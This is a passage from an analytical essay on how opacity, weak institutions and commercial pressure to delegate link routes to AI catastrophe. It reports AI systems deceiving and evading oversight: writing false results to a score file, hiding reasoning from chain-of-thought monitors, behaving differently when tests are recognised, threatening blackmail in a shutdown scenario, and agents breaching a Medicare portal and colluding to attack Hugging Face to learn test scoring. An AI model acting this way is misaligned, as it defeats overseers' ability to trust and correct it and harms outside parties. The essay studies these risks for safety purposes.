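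Faster progress might also shorten a dangerous period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Rivalry between two nuclear powers building advanced AI is a state risk. Suppose it carries a 1% chance of catastrophic war each year and lasts until AI reaches some very high level. If that takes ten years, the total chance of war is 9.6%. If progress is twice as fast, the rivalry lasts five years and the chance is 4.9%, which is 4.7 percentage points lower. Building the first AI system capable of taking over the world is a step risk, and faster progress increases it. On these figures, doubling the pace lowers the overall danger only if it adds less than roughly 4.7 points to the step risks.

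That condition may be hard to meet, because the yearly chance of war might not stay at 1%. Forethought expects very rapid technological progress to significantly raise the yearly chance of global catastrophe for many years. If doubling the pace also doubled the yearly chance of war to 2%, the total over five years would be 9.6% again, so moving faster would not have reduced the risk. It is also far from certain that very advanced AI would end the rivalry. The argument for speed works better for dangers that AI doesn't increase, such as natural pandemics, but AI increases the danger from all four routes.

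One of Forethought's proposals is to speed up AI progress now so that it is slower later. If researchers improved AI algorithms as much as possible today, fewer improvements would be left to find once AI was doing the research itself. The fastest period of progress would then be slower, and governments would have had good AI advice for longer before it began. But capable AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. The plan also works only if today's discoveries leave fewer for AI to make later. If they led to further discoveries instead, AI would reach dangerous levels of capability earlier and still be improving just as fast at that point.

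## The opacity of neural networks

Faster progress is dangerous partly because developers need time to study each new system, and neural networks are slow to study because they are opaque. Developers can read every number in a trained network. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that they can also see the simulated neurons, the connections between them and which neurons become active when the network answers a question. But they can't reliably say why the network gave that answer, or what it would do in a different situation.

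In ordinary software such as a video game, a character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. By contrast, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) compares making an AI model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis, but not where each leaf goes. Developers likewise choose the data and the training method, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well.

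Neural networks are opaque even to people with full access to them, so opacity is different from corporate secrecy. A law could force a secretive company to hand its model to inspectors, but they would have the same difficulty making sense of its billions of numbers. Models that anyone can download are just as opaque. Opacity is also different from complexity. An airliner has millions of parts, but each one has a drawing and an engineer who can explain what it is for.

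Amodei claims that many of the risks people associate with AI ultimately result from opacity, and would be much easier to deal with if researchers could see what models were doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose roughly forty authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, says much the same about advanced AI agents. If they are right, opacity could be a shared cause of several routes to catastrophe.

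### Amodei's claim, route by route

The claim is most convincing for misalignment. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has good goals, and neither does asking it, which Amodei compares to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. Opacity takes away the most direct way of finding a bad goal, though it doesn't create one. It also makes the danger harder to prove. If nobody can catch a model planning to seize power, researchers can offer only theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable. A company under pressure to release then has little reason to wait.

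Opacity also contributes to misuse, though the link is weaker. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway. Because nobody can locate all the dangerous knowledge in a model, developers can't be sure they have removed it or prove that the model will always refuse. Amodei notes that the only way to discover a jailbreak is to try it.

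Testing can still make jailbreaks rare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists them significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company achieved through training and testing. But if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Some misuse doesn't depend on opacity. A dictator with an obedient AGI has no safeguards to bypass, and reading its inner workings would help him check that it was still loyal.

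Opacity affects erosion in two opposite ways. If an AI system rejects a benefit claim and nobody can say why, there is no reasoning for the claimant to contest or an auditor to check, so people gradually lose the ability to correct such decisions. But opacity also keeps AI out of some decisions. Amodei mentions mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Lenders could hand more of these decisions to AI if researchers learned to explain the models, and Amodei wants Anthropic to offer such explanations commercially in industries that need them. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

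Opacity is only weakly and indirectly linked to conflict, and Amodei doesn't make the link himself. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build AI that could find each other's submarines. An inspector with full access to a Chinese model might still be unable to tell whether it had this ability, which would make the treaty harder to trust. But the inspector probably wouldn't get that access, since neither country would want to show a rival its military models. And a treaty that instead limited the number of chips in a data centre could be checked without understanding the models.

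The following invented figures show how such uneven links affect the total. They are based on an assumed 50% chance that models will still be opaque when they become dangerous.

| Route | Models still opaque | Researchers can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 16% | 4% |
| Misuse | 12% | 8% |
| Conflict | 11% | 9% |
| Erosion | 10% | 10% |
| At least one | 40.8% | 27.7% |

Each route has a 10% chance overall of leading to catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 34.2%, compared with 34.4% if the routes were independent. A driver that strongly affects one route and weakly affects the others hardly correlates them. Learning to read the models would still lower that chance by 13 percentage points, with about two-thirds of the reduction coming through misalignment. So Amodei could be right that opacity is important even if it does little to make the routes rise and fall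 together.

### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Early researchers found single neurons in image-recognition systems that responded to wheels or cars. Most neurons in language models mix many concepts, but researchers found ways to separate some of these concepts. By April 2025, Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

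In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for the internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. They calculate how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its later output, and average the results over a thousand texts to find its general tendencies. These averages let them list words the model is disposed to say at a given moment, including words it never writes.

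For example, when a model completes a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, it writes "8" without mentioning spiders, but "spider" appears on the list. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. The pattern therefore helps produce the answer.

The method can also reveal hidden aims. Anthropic's researchers used it on a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. The model's output looked normal on ordinary requests, but the list at the start of its response included "secretly" and "fraud". During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared on the list while the model was writing false results to a score file.

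Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the method is enough to monitor a model. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and models can do well-practised tasks without them. A harmful habit might therefore go unnoticed if training had reinforced it often enough. The method also works poorly for concepts without a single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense. A fault that colleagues have planted is probably also easier to find than one that nobody suspects.

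In his 2025 essay, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the dangerous systems would arrive before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems.

### Written reasoning as a window

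A person or another AI system can more easily see part of what a model is doing by checking its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this text is informative. First, nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row without writing something down, so the text serves as working memory for long problems. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In some experiments, models that were about to cheat wrote "Let's hack".

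Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that models' written reasoning might stop being useful for monitoring them. More reinforcement learning could make the text less readable, and training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could make the text less faithful to how it reaches its decisions. New designs might also let models reason without words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise concluded that current models could typically be monitored on tasks that required written reasoning, but that there was no guarantee this would last.

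On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. It is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If future models continue this trend, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

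Three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the subject, *An Alien Mind* (2026). *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, interprets him as saying that alignment techniques are inadequate and that monitoring is starting to fail.

Some of the evidence is more reassuring. Astra evaded monitors mostly when OpenAI had told it to, and it showed no sign of being able to hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Monitors caught more when they could see its actions as well as its reasoning. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so part of the improvement might come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

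Models may also become more opaque because opaque designs can be cheaper to run. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, Kahn (2026) reports that Astra does part of its reasoning by passing information through the same block of layers several times without writing out the steps. Studies have found that this technique can cut a model's computing needs by 50% to 90%, and business customers have been complaining about their AI bills. OpenAI says it limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that it is quite confident that design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

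Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further. If they did, opacity would be partly a result of racing. A company that gives up readable reasoning to keep pace with cheaper rivals does so for much the same reason it might test less thoroughly, so racing and opacity would tend to get worse together.

### Models that recognise tests

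If developers can't see why a model behaves well, they have to judge it by its behaviour in tests, which works only if it behaves the same way outside them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and computer tasks. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three leading American companies in the study scored higher than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal difference between how test prompts and real ones were processed in all six models it examined.

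A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it. The clearest evidence of a model doing so comes from Anthropic. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who was planning to shut it down, but it never did. Its internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

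Other results are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers. It also mentions experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested did affect its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

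Evaluators have begun to qualify their conclusions because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model referred to being in a test in 41% of samples at a very high level of reasoning effort and in 51% at the maximum. According to the system card, Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

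Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If a test catches 90% of such models and passes every harmless one, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and behaves perfectly when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%.

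### How much understanding do we need?

People are opaque too. A bank can't read its cashiers' minds, but it can audit the accounts and require two signatures for a large payment. Similar checks would limit the harm an untrustworthy AI system could do. However, the two signatures protect the bank only because cashiers differ. If 1% of cashiers are thieves, the chance that two chosen at random are both thieves is about 1 in 10,000. If the bank replaces them with copies of one AI system that has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both signers are dishonest is 1 in 100.

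Testing is a weaker substitute for understanding in AI than in medicine, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Doctors could prescribe aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, since a drug can't change its behaviour because it is in a trial. Developers can make their tests harder to recognise, and OpenAI does this by replaying its employees' real coding tasks with simulated tools. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good way to find mistakes that models make in everyday work. It is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of a system that would misbehave only if it had a real chance of taking control, because no developer can safely give it that chance.

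Better understanding could also make AI more capable. Engineers might use it to fix a model's weaknesses, and firms would adopt models they could explain. Gurnee and colleagues have already turned their findings into a training method. They trained a model to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted its work, and it became more honest even when it was not interrupted. On one test, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. This is a gain for safety, but they describe the method as general-purpose, so a developer could presumably use it for other purposes.

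In Carlsmith's terms, interpretability can extend both the safety range and the capability frontier. It probably helps safety more, because companies could keep building models without understanding them, as they have so far, but ruling out a hidden goal seems very hard without looking inside. That advantage depends on how developers use what they find. Amodei warns against training models directly on interpretability readings, because the readings would then no longer be an independent check. A developer who trained a model until "secretly" stopped appearing in the readings might get one that was just as deceptive but harder to catch.

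## Weak institutions

An opaque AI system is less dangerous if someone outside the company can require an audit, or keep the system away from power grids and weapons until it passes one. This is the job of institutions, meaning governments, regulators, international bodies and the companies' own boards and safety committees. An institution is weak if it lacks the knowledge, authority, speed or will to deal with a danger. A restaurant inspector, for example, may not know that a kitchen has rats. She may know but lack the power to close it, need six months to do so, or choose not to because the owner is a friend. Customers get sick in all four cases, but hiring more inspectors would not stop this one from protecting her friend.

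There were examples of each lack in 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, admitted in November that the European Commission had no overall picture of incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some of them from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. American agencies lack authority because the White House accord on AI safety is voluntary. Australia's government was slow to pass on a warning about the country's health system.

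Lack of will is harder to establish. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that AI had some bad elements and needed care, but that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might restrain it. This counts as weakness only if the danger is large enough to justify such rules, and someone who thinks the risks are small would call it good judgment.

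### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

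OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and 92 days after the breach itself. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, so the government was responsible for only about a tenth of the delay.

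The harm was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Australia was therefore relying on a foreign company's willingness to report its own failure. The government is now considering a law to make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.

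### Competence as a common cause

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how competence links different failures. He used the term "saving throws", which in role-playing games are dice rolls that can still save a character from harm. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, lists some of them in his summary of the interview. Alignment may turn out not to be a problem, a little effort may be enough to solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would prevent disaster, so they would protect people far better if they failed independently, as would Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques.

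Christiano pointed out that an incompetent society is more likely both to fail at the technical problem and to fail to coordinate, so the two failures are not independent. A shortage of people who understand advanced AI, for example, could leave a company with poor safety research and a regulator unable to tell that the research was poor.

But he also thought that strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. A partial solution to alignment might be enough if companies also released their systems cautiously, even though neither would be enough alone.

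Suppose that technical work and coordination each get a score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and that a score of 8 or more on either one prevents catastrophe. The table gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the two scores are independent and when a single level of competence determines both. Each case is shown with and without a rule that lets partial successes add up.

| What prevents catastrophe | Independent scores | Same score for both |
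|---|---|---|
| At least 8 on either one | 51% | 30% |
| At least 8 on either one, or a total of at least 10 | 66% | 60% |

Linking the two scores lowers the chance of safety by 21 percentage points when only outright success counts, but by only 6 when partial successes add up. The rule is invented, but it shows why treating each safeguard as a complete success or a complete failure can exaggerate the damage from correlation. A high score on one safeguard can make up for a low score on the other, but a society that scores 4 on both still fails, and a society that incompetent would probably be in danger from the other routes too.

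A society can be competent enough to build advanced AI but too incompetent to control it, because companies build the systems and governments are supposed to control them. A country with brilliant engineers can also have a health agency that checks its security inbox once a day.

### How weak institutions affect each route

For misalignment, the main weakness is the lack of an enforceable safety standard. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified it. Without a similar rule for AI, a company decides for itself whether its evidence of safety is good enough. Weak institutions also make racing worse, because without a common rule a cautious company falls behind.

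Misuse becomes easier when biosecurity and cyber defence are poor. For biosecurity, a government could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order, and it could stockpile masks and pay for vaccine factories before an outbreak. For cyber defence, the Medicare case is direct evidence that one weakness can contribute to two routes. Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and warned that other people might deliberately use agents in the same way. A flaw that let in a disobedient agent would also have let in one that was following a criminal's instructions, so fixing it protects against both.

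Rivals may have no way to check each other's claims or talk during a crisis, which makes conflict more likely. Suppose an American company's AI agent, during a test, broke into a Chinese military network instead of an Australian health website. Beijing would see an attack from American servers. If the company took a month to tell anyone, the White House might truthfully deny knowing about it, and Beijing might not believe the denial. A working hotline would help, but only if the company told its own government first.

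Countering erosion requires someone with the power to stop or reverse the transfer of decisions to AI. A parliament could require that a human official be able to overturn any automated decision on welfare or parole, and that agencies keep enough trained staff to make that possible. An understaffed agency has more reason to hand decisions over, and once it has, it may lose the expertise to judge whether the system is working. Weak institutions can therefore be a result of erosion as well as a cause.

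Better institutions would probably reduce the danger from all four routes, which makes weak institutions one of the broadest shared causes. But nobody has measured the size of the effect, and different routes need different institutions. An excellent food and drug agency, for example, would help against a pandemic but not in a missile crisis. The routes are therefore less correlated than they would be if a single body were responsible for all of them.

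### Laws and talks in 2026

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also set up a tool for whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their agents had caused and which of those incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible, but by early December there was still no sign of a fine.

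The reach of these powers is also unclear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude the ones that escaped from tests. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If courts accept this reading, the EU could punish an escape but would have little control over the precautions that might have prevented it.

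The EU's record with social media suggests that enforcement will be slow. It has supervised large platforms under its Digital Services Act since April 2023 and has opened more than a dozen cases, but inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts only three firms it has fined. The Commission says its decisions have to hold up in court, and that it would rather get companies to improve than punish them. Both positions are reasonable, but at the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of the tasks AI can do would double about eight times in three years.

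The US government has chosen to rely on cooperation. The one-page White House accord asks each company for safety controls, audits, an internal safety team and a board committee that checks whether problems get fixed. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cites a report arguing that the government will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems itself. An executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and imposes no duties on companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says the accord could matter legally because voluntary promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

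Some American states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. These laws mainly address the lack of knowledge, and neither sets a technical standard that a model must meet before release.

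The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in May, after a gap that began in 2024. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing good testing practices and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These are the right topics for reducing the risk of an accidental war.

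Progress since then has been modest. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is a useful shared norm, but neither leader announced a way to verify it. An inspector who examined a missile system in peacetime couldn't be sure it would still wait for a human in a war.

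### Strong states that govern badly

A powerful state can still have weak institutions. The Soviet state had plenty of authority but was bad at letting unwelcome information reach the people who needed it. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Soviet authorities evacuated a city of nearly 50,000 people in a few hours, which few democracies could have done. But the evacuation came a day and a half after the explosion, and officials had failed to properly warn the reactor's operators about a design flaw that engineers had noticed three years before the disaster.

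A state like this could lower the risk of some AI catastrophes. It could close a reckless laboratory overnight and make it very hard for a terrorist to obtain a powerful model. But it might also use AI to crush its opponents or frighten its neighbours, and officials who feared their leader might hide signs that a system was out of control. The overall risk of misuse could rise or fall, because terrorists would be less likely to misuse AI but rulers would be more likely to. The risk of war might also rise.

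Institutional weakness is therefore a shared cause only if "strong" means honest and accountable as well as powerful. A forecaster who is unsure only about how much control governments will have over AI shouldn't assume that the risks from all four routes will rise and fall together.

### Waiting for a shock

Many safety rules exist because of earlier disasters. The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, and governments agreed on international rules for safety at sea less than two years later. Institutions that look weak today might improve quickly after a serious AI accident. Shah is optimistic for a similar reason. He expects warning signs that AI researchers won't ignore, because nobody wants to build a misaligned system. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at around 90%, even without extra effort from people who work specifically on protecting the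 long-term future.

His optimism depends on gradual progress. He put the chance of doom at 70% if AI capability jumped suddenly, though he was much less sure of this figure. Fast progress therefore increases the danger from slow institutions, and vice versa.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents led the company to review old training incidents, which is how it found the Medicare breach. It has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it now notifies those affected immediately. Australia set up a task force, and its government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, however, that summer's incidents led to an accord that nobody can enforce.

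Suppose the shared driver in the moderate version of the two-state model is institutional weakness, and a warning has a 40% chance of turning bad institutions into good ones before any catastrophe. The chance that institutions are bad then falls from 25% to 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 26.1% to 18.8%, which is a large benefit but leaves most of the risk in place.

Warnings are also more likely on some routes than others. Misaligned agents and criminals will probably cause many small disasters before they cause a large one, and these can serve as warnings if somebody notices them. War gives fewer chances to learn, though near misses can help. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Erosion may never produce a shock that could serve as a warning.

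## Commercial pressure to hand decisions to AI systems

A welfare office may hand decisions to AI because it lacks the staff to make them. A company usually does so because AI is cheaper or faster than its staff, and because it expects its competitors to do the same. Handing over decisions is called delegation, and it comes in degrees.

### From advice to acting alone

A supermarket might use AI to order fruit. If the AI only advises, it suggests 400 crates of bananas and a manager places the order. If it acts with approval, it prepares the order and sends it once she clicks "yes". If it acts with review afterwards, it sends orders itself and she reviews them on Friday. If it acts alone, she learns of a bad order only when the fruit rots.

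Engineers have long used scales like this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a further step, at which a system can pass some of its authority to other agents. The supermarket's AI might then set up a second agent to bargain with growers, and the manager might not know it exists.

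A company can delegate more to an AI system than its rules say. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) asks how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". A manager who clicks "yes" 300 times a day without reading has let the AI act alone. AI systems can also gain influence when they only give advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete directly with AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even while a human still approves everything.

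### Two supermarkets

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that automate even though they can all see that automation will hurt them. In a simplified example, a town has two supermarkets, and each can save $6 million a year by replacing staff with AI. The staff it lays off used to spend $4 million a year on groceries at each store. If lost sales count fully as lost profit, automating saves a supermarket $6 million and loses it $4 million, for a net gain of $2 million, while its rival loses $4 million. The table shows one supermarket's change in profit, in millions of dollars.

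| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its staff | 0 | −4 |
| It automates | +2 | −2 |

Each supermarket is $2 million better off automating than keeping its staff, whatever its rival does. So both automate, and each ends up $2 million worse off than if neither had, while the laid-off staff also lose.

More competition makes the problem worse. If ten supermarkets shared the town's customers, one that automated would bear only $0.8 million of the $8 million in lost sales. A single supermarket would bear the whole loss, so it would keep its staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A tax could work, however. With two supermarkets, if each had to pay $4 million for automating, equal to the loss it causes its rival, its $2 million gain would become a $2 million loss.

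The harm in this model is lost sales, and it would disappear if the laid-off workers soon found equally well-paid jobs. New kinds of work have largely replaced automated jobs in the past, but nobody knows whether they will do so with AI. Loss of human control could follow the same pattern even without lost sales. A firm that stops reviewing its AI's decisions immediately saves the reviewer's salary. Its contribution to a society-wide loss of control is too small to notice, and nearly all of the harm falls on other people.

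Firms have reason to keep some checks on their AI, since they pay for many of its mistakes. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that getting people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. If the fruit-ordering system makes one serious mistake a week, a manager who reads the orders will soon find one. If it makes one every ten years, she has to read about 520 weeks of orders to find it, and the company would have to pay her a great deal to stay alert.

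### How much companies have handed over

Some companies now push their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. The paper studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting.

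The company came close to its goal in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number each reviewer had to check had roughly doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more of the changes than humans were, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. In practice, the company was moving from AI that acts with approval towards AI that acts alone. The share of changes that engineers had to undo didn't rise, so the automated checks were probably good enough for ordinary faults. This is much weaker evidence that the checks would catch rare, serious faults, or faults that a system hides on purpose.

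AI companies delegate some of their most sensitive work to AI systems. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though humans still supervise that work. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Fortune (2026) notes that the company was preparing to go public when it released the coding figures, so it had a reason to make Claude look capable.

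Most companies have delegated much less. According to Census figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Many of those firms probably use it only for advice. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

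Flat profits don't show that the pressure to delegate is weak, because in the supermarket example each firm gains by automating even though both end up with lower profits. A simpler explanation for flat profits is that agents don't save companies much money yet. He and colleagues point out that the evidence for productivity gains is far more modest than industry leaders' promises, and cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI. Even at the company they studied, which put no limit on spending on AI tools, output barely changed when the goal was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and doubled only after roughly nine months of use.

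Some executives expected faster change. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote Jack Dorsey, who cut nearly half of the payments company Block's 10,000 staff in February 2026 and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The Census and McKinsey figures give little sign that most are about to, but they do show firms delegating more to AI before it has clearly benefited them, as one would expect if they were afraid of falling behind.

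### One decision, two routes

Delegating decisions to AI makes a takeover by misaligned AI easier. Suppose a supermarket lets its AI order stock, pay suppliers and set prices without asking anyone. If the AI has goals of its own, it already has money, passwords and suppliers who are used to following its instructions, without having to break in anywhere. After two years without a serious mistake, it also has the trust of the people who might have stopped it.

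The same decision contributes to erosion even if the AI is perfectly obedient. The supermarket no longer needs buyers who could go on strike or refuse to deal with a supplier that uses forced labour. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of people's influence comes from being needed in this way. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that had AI do all this would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

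Delegation can affect misuse and conflict too. A dictator would find it easier to seize power with an army that couldn't refuse his orders. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries set up systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a catastrophic war. In another version, humans make the final decision, but the war still starts because they have orders to retaliate and their only information comes from the faulty system.

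In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents went far beyond their task. OpenAI was running a hacking test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

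The attack shows that a company can have hundreds of agents working together without knowing what the agents are doing. A firm that used as many agents to run its business could have the same problem, with real bank accounts and customers involved. The attack is not evidence that commercial pressure causes such incidents, because the agents were taking a test.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

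Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims, which in simpler terms are as follows.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
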